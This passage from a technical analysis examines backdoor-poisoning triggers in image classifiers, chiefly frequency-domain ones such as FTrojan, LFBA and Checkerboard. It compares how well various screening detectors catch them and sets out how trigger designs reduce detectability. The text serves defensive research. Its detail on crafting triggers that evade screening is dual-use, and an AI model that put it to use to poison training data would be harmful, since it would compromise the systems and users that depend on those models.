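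| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 61.17% | 98.01% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tuned on 100 TSRD images | TSRD | 82.53% | 89.83% | 24.8% |

On German signs, the CIFAR-10 detector had a detection rate of 99.61%, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the clean signs ($100+99.61-2\times68.23=63.15$). The other triggers give almost the same result in that test because the clean half of the test set did not change. Traffic signs have sharp borders and lettering, which may resemble pasted-in triggers to a detector trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

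Tuning on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies lowered the false-alarm rate to 17%, but it also cut the detection rate for a blended-picture trigger from 96% to 46%.

The 2.3% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 would be tolerable for a screener who deletes suspect images, since it would remove about 1,150 of 50,000 clean images. However, Zeng and colleagues got that rate by training the detector on the full clean training set, and a screener who had 50,000 clean images from the right source would hardly need the suspect ones. A screener would more realistically train the detector on some other public dataset, and false alarms are worst in that case.

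The network trained on DCT coefficients caught 98% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a 2.3% false-alarm rate, whereas a comparison detector trained on pixels caught an average of only 26% at 1.8%. The DCT adds no information, and a matched filter has the same detectability index with or without it. The transform seems to help by making the same evidence easier for the network to learn.

These results provide little evidence about frequency-domain triggers. The main test used white squares, stamped logos, blended pictures, everyday objects and artificially generated facial features, nearly all designed in pixel space and many visible. The closest to a spectral trigger was a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, which the detector caught 99.99% of the time on CIFAR-10. None of the triggers changed a few chosen frequency coefficients by a fixed amount, as FTrojan does.

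### Frequencies that sway a trained model

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, started from a model that already had a backdoor. They asked which Fourier magnitudes have the most influence on the model's output for a given image. If a trigger occupies particular frequencies, the model should depend on those frequencies when the trigger is present and on others when it is absent. Their detector, FREAK, works as follows:

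1. Take the model's score for the class it predicts, and calculate how much the score would change if each Fourier magnitude rose slightly.
2. Mark the 5,000 most influential frequencies, and count the marks in small blocks to make a coarse map.
3. Average the maps of 32 clean images to make a reference.
4. Measure how far the maps of another 128 clean images are from the reference. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many marks would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other.
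5. Fit a normal distribution to those distances and calculate how likely each one is (as a log-likelihood).
6. Flag a new image if its log-likelihood is more than one standard deviation from the average for clean images.

The table gives the results on ImageNet photographs, using 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images for each trigger.

| Trigger | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
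| FTrojan (fixed DCT coefficients) | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| Replaced DFT coefficients | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FIBA (blended magnitudes) | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| Small patch | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| Sine wave | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blended picture | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 2.34% | 1.95% |

FREAK did well on all three triggers designed in the frequency domain. FIBA was the hardest of them because it alters low frequencies, which the model also uses for clean images. FREAK did little better than chance on warped images, where its detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate.

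Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the detector caught the sine wave because the wave has a high frequency. That is doubtful if they used the original design, which has only six cycles across the image.

The normal distribution in step 5 doesn't reliably predict the false-alarm rate. If the distances were normally distributed, the one-standard-deviation rule would flag at least 12% of clean images, but the measured rates were between 1.4% and 5.3%. A stricter rule reduces false alarms but can also lower the detection rate. With a limit of four standard deviations, FIBA's false-alarm rate fell to 1.25% and its detection rate fell to 65%, while FTrojan's detection rate stayed at 100%.

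FREAK needs the backdoored model, and Hammoud and colleagues tested it on images arriving after training, so it is not yet a screen for training data. A screener could train a temporary model on the suspect set and run FREAK on the same images, but the results might differ because the model has already fitted those images. Clean-label poisoning could be even harder to detect, because the image's ordinary content also supports the label. The FREAK paper gives the poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another, both far above the 0.1% at which FTrojan can work.

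The map of influential frequencies might also help a correlation detector by indicating where the trigger could be, so the screener could search for a template among fewer coefficients. The screener would still have to average the images to find the trigger's sign or phase, which the map doesn't give. Marking 5,000 of the 50,176 frequencies in a 224×224 channel cuts the list of candidates only about tenfold, which lowers the threshold only slightly under the normal model.

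Hammoud and colleagues also tried using the map to repair images. On CIFAR-10, they deleted the most influential quarter of the magnitudes and had a second network fill them in. FTrojan's success rate fell from 100% to 0.85%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92.8% to 91.1%. JPEG compression also disabled FTrojan but lowered accuracy to 85.1%. This comparison is weak because the success rates for JPEG and the other rival filters are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests they come from only 14 test images. The repair was much less effective on ImageNet.

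### Principal components of a network's features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* applies principal component analysis to a network's features (the numbers a later layer produces for each image) rather than to the images.

The screener trains a network on the suspect data, collects the features of all the images in one class and subtracts their average. The screener then finds the direction in which the features vary most. An image's outlier score is the square of its position along that direction. The screener removes the images with the highest scores, repeats this for every other class, and trains a new network on the remaining images.

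The paper proves when this works. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, the average clean and poisoned images differ by a vector $\Delta$, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold along the main direction puts less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. The averages must therefore be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, or 4.2 if the share is 34.5%, as in the earlier FTrojan example.

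Raw pixels fall far short of this condition because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the most variable direction, which in photographs is mostly overall brightness. If the average brightness of 32×32 images has a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, the DCT coefficient for brightness has a standard deviation of $32\times30=960$. Even with 34.5% of the class poisoned, a trigger would then need a length of about 4,000 to meet the condition, while FTrojan's four changes of 30 have a combined length of 60.

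*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* reports that the method failed when applied to pixels. The paper's triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes, and the method missed them even without the random shifts and flips that normally blur a fixed pattern during training.

That failure is not strong evidence against using principal components in the frequency domain, because rescaling the DCT coefficients to equal variance changes the calculation. With a standard deviation of 10 and uncorrelated coefficients, FTrojan separates the two groups by 6 standard deviations, more than the required 4.2. But with only 50 poisoned images in the class, the required separation rises to 25 standard deviations. Meeting this requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work somewhat below it.

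A trained network does some of this rescaling. In dirty-label poisoning, the trigger predicts the target class almost perfectly, so training strengthens the network's response to it. Brightness is much less useful for telling birds from aeroplanes, so training is unlikely to amplify it.

The paper measured the effect by adding poisoned aeroplane images to the bird class. The class's average feature vector moved by only 8% of its length, but the first singular value, which measures spread along the main direction, grew by 35%, and the second grew by 8%. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class increased the first singular value by 85% and the second by 16%.

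The paper reports tests of the method with 250 or 500 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class. In many of them, the method removed every poisoned image. The worst case left 57 of 250, but the backdoor still failed after retraining. The trigger worked 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without it. The method also succeeded when cats and dogs were merged into a single class, which is reassuring because subgroups within a class can look like poisoning.

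The method produces false alarms by design, because the screener has to guess the largest plausible number of poisoned images and remove one and a half times that number from every class. If the guess is 250, the screener removes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, of which at least 3,500 are clean, a false-alarm rate of about 7%. If the guess is 500, the rate is about 14%.

### Screening by how stable the predictions are

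A backdoored model tends to assign a triggered image to the target class even after the image has been slightly damaged, whereas its predictions for clean images are less stable. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect triggers. It trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image three times, and records the largest change in any class's predicted probability each time. The image's score is the average of these three values, and an unusually low score suggests a trigger.

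The screener sets the threshold using 100 set-aside clean images, and the detector flags a training image if its score is among roughly the lowest 5% of their scores. If the clean training images and the set-aside images are interchangeable, the expected false-alarm rate is at most $5\%+1/101$, or 6.0%, regardless of the shape of the score distribution. None of the other detectors comes as close to having a calculated false-alarm rate.

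The measured rates were often higher. On CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% across ten attacks and exceeded 6% for seven of them. With 100 set-aside images, chance would make the rate vary by about 2.3 percentage points between runs, too little to explain the 19.6% rate.

A more likely explanation is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the set-aside ones. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have already fitted, so clean training images would have unusually stable predictions and set off false alarms. A correlation detector with a known template doesn't have this problem.

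Lin and colleagues prove that any image their detector flags must have a trigger of at least a certain size. They call the detector "certified" because they claim the converse, that detection is guaranteed above that size, but their proof does not establish this. The measured detection rates are therefore better evidence than the certificate.

The comparison included 12 other detectors. The next table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate for RPP and five of them. Confusion training retrains the network with deliberately mislabelled clean images, which makes clean images hard to fit but leaves the trigger easy. TED tracks the network's responses to an image from layer to layer, and BBCaL tests how predictions change under random disturbance. In the last column, the largest class is 100 times as large as each of the others.

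| Detector | Chessboard, equal classes | Sine wave, equal classes | Sine wave, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 61.0% / 20.1% | 10.0% / 5.0% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 78.9% / 10.4% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 92.0% / 19.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TED | 100.0% / 2.9% | 91.1% / 13.6% | 70.3% / 20.4% |
| BBCaL | 98.9% / 10.1% | 98.3% / 13.1% | 52.0% / 30.7% |
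| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 98.5% / 3.2% | 73.9% / 12.9% |

Like the sine wave, the chessboard is simple in the frequency domain. If it alternates from pixel to pixel, it is a single wave at the highest possible frequency. The comparison did not include FTrojan or FIBA.

FTrojan is also fainter than most of the triggers that Lin and colleagues considered. With pixel values on the usual scale of 0 to 1, its PSNR of 40.9 dB corresponds to a total size of 0.5, whereas their main tests of the chessboard used at least 0.8. In a separate test with sizes below 0.8, 10% of the images poisoned and equal class sizes, RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned images but had a false-alarm rate of 15.9%.

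Unequal class sizes, which are usual in images collected from the web, affected every detector and stopped several from working. They would also weaken the class-average test, though not a correlation detector for a known trigger. Suppose the target class has 5,000 images, the other nine classes have 25 each, and the attacker poisons 0.3% of the set, or 16 images. If each FTrojan coefficient has a standard deviation of 10, the trigger shifts the target class's average for that coefficient by only 0.7 standard errors.

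A detector of this kind also depends on the preliminary model having learned the backdoor. With equal classes and the chessboard trigger, RPP's detection rate was 88.1% after 20 passes through the data and 98.5% after 100. If the final model learned faint triggers better than the preliminary one, the screen could miss a backdoor that works in the final model.

### A correlation detector in feature space

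*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the highest average detection rate in either comparison, and its last step is a correlation. It also starts by training a network on the suspect data and needs 30 trusted images from each class. For each suspect image, SCR finds the weighted average of the trusted images' features that best matches the suspect image's features, then subtracts that average and keeps the remainder.

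SCR resembles watermark detection with access to the original image, except that it must build a substitute for the original from other images in the same class.

The next step is to look for a shift that many of the remainders in a class have in common. SCR models each class as a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown vector $u$. It screens a class only if the estimated shift is much larger than in most other classes. In those classes, each image's score is

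$$s_i=\frac{u^{\top}r_i}{\|u\|}$$

where $r_i$ is the remainder for image $i$. This is linear correlation with $u$ as the carrier. Under the mixture model, it is also the best possible test, for the same reason as with watermarks. The trusted images determine the threshold, with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%.

The table gives detection and false-alarm rates from Yang and colleagues' comparison, dated November 2026. FTrojan was in 5% of each training set, and the sine wave was in 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole set. The last column is the average over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10.

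| Detector | FTrojan, CIFAR-10 | FTrojan, CIFAR-100 | FTrojan, Tiny ImageNet | Sine wave, CIFAR-10 | Average, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100.0% / 15.7% | 99.9% / 1.4% | 100.0% / 3.3% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 74.1% / 19.9% |
| SCAn | 100.0% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% | wrong class | 40.0% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 100.0% / 3.7% | 99.2% / 3.9% | 100.0% / 5.1% | 99.4% / 2.7% | 81.2% / 3.9% |
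| FLARE | 99.7% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 0.0% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 97.0% / 0.0% | 41.3% / 10.3% |
| AGPD | 98.8% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 35.0% | 100.0% / 11.6% | 71.2% / 4.1% |
| Confusion training | 100.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 0.5% | 99.4% / 3.3% | 80.3% / 2.8% |
| SPECTRE | 95.3% / 0.3% | 81.7% / 1.0% | 90.7% / 0.5% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 86.0% / 3.1% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.4% / 5.0% | 99.2% / 5.1% | 100.0% / 5.1% | 100.0% / 5.0% | 83.2% / 5.0% |
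| SCR | 100.0% / 2.1% | 100.0% / 0.2% | 100.0% / 0.1% | 100.0% / 1.7% | 99.7% / 2.0% |

SPECTRE extends Spectral Signatures by whitening the features, much as a matched filter does. Yang and colleagues' figures for it are flattering because they supplied the target class and the number of poisoned images.

FTrojan was fairly easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, eight of the nine detectors caught at least 95% of its poisoned images, and SCAn and FLARE did so with almost no false alarms on any of the three datasets. SCR's advantage is its consistency across attacks. It detected at least 98% of poisoned images in every test, while each of the others failed on at least one attack per dataset. When Yang and colleagues ran it on clean training sets, it flagged nothing.

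Detection depended heavily on the direction of the shift. Scoring images by the size of the remainder instead of its projection on $u$ lowered the average detection rate from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Generic outlier tests on DCT coefficients missed FTrojan for a similar reason.

The false-alarm rates are low partly because SCR screens few classes. The 2.1% rate for FTrojan on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 1,000 clean images. If SCR screened only the target class, it discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images, far more than the intended 1%. When Yang and colleagues made SCR screen every class, the average false-alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

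They attribute this to SCR fitting the direction $u$ to the suspect images, which makes those images score higher along $u$ than the trusted images do, even when all of them are clean. A pixel-domain correlator would have the same problem if its template came from the images under test. Suppose the template is the average of 5,000 clean images with 3,072 rescaled coefficients each. Each image is part of the template, which raises its score by $\sqrt{3072/5000}$, or 0.78 standard deviations. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would then give 6%. Keeping only the few coefficients with significant shifts, or making the template from one half of the images and testing the other half, largely avoids this.

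The extra deletions reduced accuracy only slightly. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.6%, compared with 95.0% for a network trained on the original clean set. The average attack success rate was 0.5%, compared with 93.6% when they removed the same number of images at random from each class.

The figures in the two comparisons can't be combined into one ranking. Confusion training had a false-alarm rate of 19.6% on the sine wave in Lin and colleagues' comparison and 3.3% in Yang and colleagues', although both used CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size. Neither comparison includes the other's new detector.

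They also leave out the most informative cases for spectral triggers. Neither tests triggers that blend Fourier magnitudes or shift phases. In the November comparison, poisoned images made up at least 9% of the target class in every test, and FTrojan's share was much larger. At that share, averaging the DCT coefficients of each class should be enough to reveal FTrojan too. Twenty poisoned images in a class of 5,000 would be a much harder test.

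### Trusted images that are not clean

Most of these detectors rely on trusted images. SCR uses 30 per class, which is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Detection can suffer if any of the trusted images are poisoned. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *Meta-Sift*, in which a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones made Zeng and colleagues' frequency-based detector perform worse than random selection. The detector probably learned from that image to treat the trigger as a normal part of clean data.

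Inspection by eye is unreliable. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. Han and colleagues propose keeping any poisoned images an expert finds and comparing the rest of the training set with verified clean and verified poisoned images. They tested this on seven clean-label attacks but do not describe any of them as spectral.

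A correlation detector for a known trigger should be less sensitive to one poisoned reference image. Suppose the trigger has a detectability index of 6 and the screener estimates the detector's mean and standard deviation from 100 trusted images, one of which is poisoned. The estimated mean rises by 0.06 and the standard deviation by 16%, so the threshold for 1% false alarms rises from 2.33 to about 2.77. The detector would still catch 99.9% of poisoned images.

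## Triggers optimised for a classifier rather than for a detector

The fourth premise of the analogy is that the trigger's designer did not design it to evade detection. Unlike watermark designers, who choose patterns that suit a detector, trigger designers choose patterns that suit a classifier, so screening depends on how often those patterns also suit the detector.

### Two design problems

A watermark designer who cares only about detection chooses the added signal $w$ to solve

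$$\max_{w}\; w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|w\|^2\le D$$

where $D$ limits the distortion. The quantity being maximised is the squared detectability index of the matched filter, and the solution puts all the energy where clean images vary least. In practice, designers give up some detectability so that the mark survives compression.

A trigger designer has to allow for the network that someone else will train:

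$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x_i+\delta),\,t\big),\qquad
\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(f_\theta(x_k+\delta),t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $t$ the target class, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, which is small when the network gives the desired label. Zeng and colleagues state the problem in nearly this form and add a penalty for rough patterns. Solving it exactly would require training a new network for every candidate trigger, so designers use shortcuts, such as testing candidates on a network they already have.

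The trigger designer's problem does not involve the covariance of clean images, $\Sigma$, so the designer is free to choose the trigger's frequency, among other properties. If the power of clean images falls as the inverse square of frequency, moving an additive trigger with an index of 8 to a quarter of its original frequency cuts the index to 2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate drops from nearly 100% to 37%, but the classifier may learn the trigger just as well.

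The designer can also replace the fixed sum $x+\delta$ with any function of the image. A network can learn from blended magnitudes or shifted phases, which give a linear detector no fixed carrier to correlate with. Even the trigger of Zeng and colleagues is not quite a fixed addition, because they rescale each altered image to the allowed pixel range instead of clipping it. The trigger's strength therefore depends on the image's contrast, though normalised correlation largely cancels this effect.

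Finally, the trigger can be weaker in training than in use. For the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the total change to an image was 2.9 times as large in use as in training. The index in the training images, which are the ones a screener sees, would therefore be about a third of its value in use.

### A smooth trigger and a retrained detector

The simplest way to make a smooth trigger is to blur an existing one. When Zeng and colleagues did this with patches and pictures, the attack succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images fell to 76.3%. Their optimised smooth trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.5%. After one pass through the data, this trigger already worked about 95% of the time, while training accuracy was still below 30%. The average spectrum of the triggered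 images had no high-frequency excess.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to update their own detector, a network that classifies DCT spectra as clean or altered. They first retrained it on images with one blurred pattern. It recognised that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but missed other blurred patterns and the optimised smooth trigger. Retraining on the smooth trigger worked better: the detector reached 82.5% accuracy on that trigger and caught 89.4% of images with unseen blurred patterns.

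An accuracy of 82.5% is modest for screening. When the retrained detector rejected suspicious images during use, the smooth trigger's overall success rate fell to 19.7%. If the triggered images that got through still activated the backdoor 97.25% of the time, the detector missed about 20% of triggered images. Its accuracy then implies a false-alarm rate of about 15%, or about 7,400 of 50,000 clean images.

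When the detector also removed images from the training set, the overall success rate fell only slightly further, to 18.0%. If the detector still missed 20% of triggered images during use, the new model must have responded to about 89% of those missed images. Cleaning the training set therefore seems to have done little to weaken the backdoor. This is plausible, because a detector that misses 20% of 5,000 poisoned images leaves about 1,000 of them, or 2% of the training set.

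### Resemblance to clean spectra as a design goal

Two later attacks are also designed to be hard to detect in the frequency spectrum. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* presents DUBA, which hides detail from another picture in the image and then mixes the result with the clean image's spectrum. It succeeded 99.98% of the time on CIFAR-10 with one standard network, at a PSNR of 38.0 dB. The trigger was weaker in training than in use, but this did not lower the success rate, which was 99.22% when the stronger version was used in both.

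Zeng and colleagues' detector flagged 50.0% of DUBA's images, 58.2% of images with FIBA's blended magnitudes, 69.0% of those with a slight warp, and more than 90% of those with a patch or a blended picture. The comparison doesn't report how many clean images the detector flagged, so the 50% is hard to interpret. If the detector also flagged half of the clean images, it did no better than chance on DUBA. If it flagged 2.3% of them, as in its original test on CIFAR-10, it could still distinguish many of DUBA's images from clean ones. Even then, removing half of the poisoned images would often leave enough to plant the backdoor.

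Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, searched for a trigger that changes only a few low-frequency DCT coefficients. Their attack, LFBA, balances the classifier's loss against a penalty for changing the spectrum. With 5% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded more than 99% of the time on all five datasets they tried. On CIFAR-10 its PSNR was 44.3 dB, compared with 41.2 dB for FTrojan in the same comparison.

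After a small Gaussian blur of the test images, LFBA still succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for FTrojan. When Qiao and colleagues let the search use the whole spectrum, the trigger succeeded 99.7% of the time without the blur but only 7.8% with it. The unrestricted search had evidently produced a trigger at higher frequencies, where a matched filter also works best. In this case, the trigger moved to frequencies that are harder to screen only because Qiao and colleagues deliberately restricted the search.

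The evidence for LFBA's spectral stealth is weaker than the evidence for its success, because Qiao and colleagues compared pictures of the average clean and poisoned spectra by eye and did not report a detection rate. Their penalty is also a poor measure of detectability. The DCT preserves distances, as they note, so penalising the size of the spectral change is the same as penalising the size of the pixel change. The penalty treats a change of 10 the same in a coefficient that hardly varies as in one that varies widely. A designer who wanted to evade a matched filter would penalise $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead.

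LFBA adds the same signal to every image, so a correlation detector can test for it. If the PSNR of 44.3 dB is averaged over all three colour channels, the trigger has a total length of about 86. If the altered coefficients are also independent and have a standard deviation of 100 in clean images, which is reasonable for fairly low frequencies, the index is 0.86. Even a screener who knew the pattern would then catch only 7% of poisoned images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

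Averaging over the target class would help. With 2,500 poisoned images in a class of 7,250, the average shifts by 25 standard errors along the trigger's direction. If the trigger spreads this shift evenly over ten coefficients, each moves by 8 standard errors, above the threshold of 5.1 for a search of the whole spectrum. But in a class this large, 8 standard errors is only 0.09 standard deviations, and clean classes can easily differ by that much at low frequencies. Aeroplanes, for instance, are often photographed against bright sky. The screener could therefore detect the shift but not tell that a trigger caused it.

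### A trigger designed to stand out

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, took almost the opposite approach. Their attack is clean-label, so the trigger has to compete with the image's own content, and they reasoned that it should stand out as much as possible from the natural variation between images. Their measure of this is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

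where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength and no entry of the pattern $\delta$ is larger than 1 in size. This is half the squared index of the matched filter, so they chose their trigger by maximising its detectability.

Yang and colleagues wanted a pattern that they could derive without any images, so they could not estimate $\Sigma$. They assumed instead that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and they used the same pattern $g$ in all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise becomes

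$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,\qquad |g_i|\le1$$

with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ positive. Each squared difference is at most 4 and each $g_i^2$ at most 1. A checkerboard of single pixels, alternating between +1 and −1, reaches all of these limits at once. The only other solution is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a change of 10 grey levels per pixel, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time. With a single poisoned image, it succeeded 74.4% of the time. The Barni sine wave succeeded 0.36% of the time under the same limits. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the checkerboard needed 520 images and a change of 16 levels to succeed 83.8% of the time. Those 520 images were 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class.

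### How visible the checkerboard is to a correlation detector

A pixel checkerboard in a 32×32 image occupies a single DFT coefficient in each channel, at 16 cycles in each direction. This coefficient is its own mirror image and therefore real, so the pattern has a sign but no phase to estimate.

The DCT is less tidy. Along one axis, its highest-frequency wave is proportional to

$$(-1)^p\sin\!\left[\frac{\pi}{32}\left(p+\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

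which alternates like the checkerboard but fades towards the edges. The share of the checkerboard's energy in this wave is

$$\frac{2}{32^2\,\sin^2(\pi/64)}=0.811$$

on each axis, or $0.811^2=0.66$ in two dimensions. The top DCT coefficient therefore holds about two thirds of the energy, the next two hold 7% each, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. A screener who tested only the top DCT coefficient would get 81% of the shift available in the DFT.

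A change of 10 levels in all 1,024 pixels of a channel shifts the DFT coefficient, scaled to preserve energy, by $10\times32=320$. If the three channels are perfectly correlated in clean images, which is the cautious assumption, combining them gives no advantage over one channel and the index is $320/\sigma$. The table also includes a weaker trigger of 4 levels. The detection rates are calculated for a normal distribution and a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

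| Assumed $\sigma$ | Index at 10 levels | Detection rate | Index at 4 levels | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | nearly 100% | 12.8 | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 16 | nearly 100% | 6.4 | 95% |
| 40 | 8 | 99.9% | 3.2 | 6% |

Heavy tails would raise the threshold because the trigger occupies only one coefficient. However, an index of 32 is well above even the 23 standard deviations required when $c=1/2$.

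The weaker trigger is realistic. When Yang and colleagues used 4 levels in training and 10 in use, the attack succeeded 95.92% of the time, no worse than with 10 levels throughout. With 4 levels in both, the rate was only 37.5%. The attacker can therefore cut the index in the training set by 60% without lowering the success rate, but when $\sigma$ is 20 or less, this is not enough to escape a screener who knows the pattern.

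Small errors of position also don't prevent detection of the checkerboard. Mirroring a 32×32 image or moving it by one pixel only reverses the checkerboard's sign, so a test for both signs still finds it. The same one-pixel shift halves the correlation of FTrojan's template.

A screener who didn't know the pattern could try averaging the DFT coefficients over each class. With 20 poisoned images among 5,000 and a $\sigma$ of 10, the average of the trigger's coefficient shifts by 9 standard errors, which is enough to find it in a search of the whole spectrum. With a $\sigma$ of 20, or with the weaker trigger, the average shifts by about 4 standard errors, which is too little for such a search.

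Looking for extreme single coefficients might work better. If all of the roughly 154 million coefficients in a CIFAR-10 training set were Laplacian, only about one would be more than 13 standard deviations from its mean. If $\sigma$ were 10, the full-strength checkerboard would exceed that limit in nearly every poisoned image. This test would not require a template or class labels, but tails heavier than Laplacian would cause many more false alarms.

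### Why detectors based on the trained model missed it

Yang and colleagues tested 19 existing defences and found none that consistently removed the backdoor without substantially reducing accuracy. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for six of the detectors.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 49.1% / 13.9% | 30.1% / 6.8% |
| ASSET | 25.0% / 38.5% | 11.2% / 25.7% |
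| PoisonSpot | 5.0% / 73.8% | not tested |
| IBD-PSC | 2.7% / 5.2% | 1.5% / 2.0% |
| Confusion training | 0.0% / 1.6% | 3.5% / 4.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.0% / 15.0% | 0.0% / 19.0% |

All six methods depend on how a trained network responds to the images. With so few poisoned images, those responses provided little evidence of poisoning on CIFAR-10. SCAn and Beatrix, which had detected FTrojan at a poisoning rate of 5%, did not identify the checkerboard's target class. A correlation detector with the right template would avoid this problem, because its score for an image does not depend on how many others are poisoned.

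FREAK's result is the most surprising because FREAK looks for frequencies that influence the model's output. When Hammoud and colleagues repeated their tests of the three frequency-domain triggers on a larger network, FREAK still detected 91% to 99.8% of triggered images, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 7%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard is too faint to produce the strong anomaly that FREAK expects. This is doubtful, because a change of 10 levels in every pixel gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB, about 19 times the energy of FTrojan's 40.9 dB trigger on CIFAR-10. A more likely reason is the way the network learned the backdoor. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set, while the checkerboard was in only 0.04% of CIFAR-10, on correctly labelled images. A network that has seen so few poisoned images may depend on the trigger's frequency in a different way, but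 no one has tested this explanation.

### Subtracting the pattern instead of testing for it

Yang and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the pattern. Their filter, Checkerboard-Notch, calculates how much of the checkerboard $Q$ an image $x$ contains:

$$c(x)=\frac{\langle x,Q\rangle}{\|Q\|^2}$$

It then subtracts $c(x)\,Q$ from the image before classification. Here $c(x)$ is the output of a linear correlation detector with template $Q$. Yang and colleagues used $c(x)$ only to filter the poisoned images. They did not compare it with a threshold, which would have provided the missing test of a correlator on such images.

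The filter cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 50.0%, and accuracy stayed at 94.7%. When the trigger in use was twice as strong, the success rate rose again to 89.2%. These rates are higher than the algebra suggests. Adding $\alpha Q$ to an image raises $c(x)$ by exactly $\alpha$, so the filter should turn clean and triggered copies of an image into the same picture:

$$x+\alpha Q-\big(c(x)+\alpha\big)Q=x-c(x)\,Q$$

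Clipping is probably why the trigger survived. In very bright or dark areas, it removes half of the checkerboard, so subtracting a uniform pattern leaves traces. A stronger trigger causes more clipping, which fits the higher success rate. Clipping would affect a detector less, because at worst it halves the correlation.

Blurring was more effective than the filter. A moderate blur reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to below 1% and the model's accuracy to 93.1%. Yang and colleagues then adapted the attack by using squares of 2×2 pixels and 100 poisoned images instead of 20. The new trigger succeeded 51% of the time against one strength of blur and 71% against another. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised both rates to at least 98%.

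Throughout these tests, the trigger in the CIFAR-10 training images stayed at a strength of 10 levels. Only the images used in the attack had an amplified trigger, so the amplification wouldn't make screening the training set any harder. The coarser checkerboard has half the frequency and occupies two mirrored pairs of DFT coefficients. If power falls as the inverse square of frequency, its index is half that of the original, or 16 for the case that gave 32. A screener who knows or guesses the new pattern could therefore still detect the trigger easily, even though the change protects it from blurring.

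### If a network can learn a trigger, can a screener detect it?

These results suggest a more general argument for screening:

1. A working backdoor proves that clean and triggered images differ in a way that a test can use.
2. The network learned this difference from the training set, which the screener also has.
3. Therefore the screener can find the poisoned images.

A backdoored network can serve as a test for its own trigger. If it assigns 96% of triggered images from other classes to the target class, and 0.5% of clean ones, its detection rate is 96% and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%. But these rates are for images classified after training, when the trigger may be stronger than it was in the training images. The test fails on clean-label poisoning, because the network assigns both the clean and the poisoned images of the target class to that class. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it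 would also flag about 250 clean images in a set of 50,000 that contained 20 poisoned ones.

The screener has all the data the network was trained on, and can even train the same network. But training only has to make the network predict labels, and does not produce a list of poisoned images or a description of the trigger. The detectors that Yang and colleagues tested try to extract this information from trained networks, and they failed on the checkerboard. Their failure doesn't show that the information is absent, but a screener can have a network that responds to the trigger and still be unable to identify the trigger.

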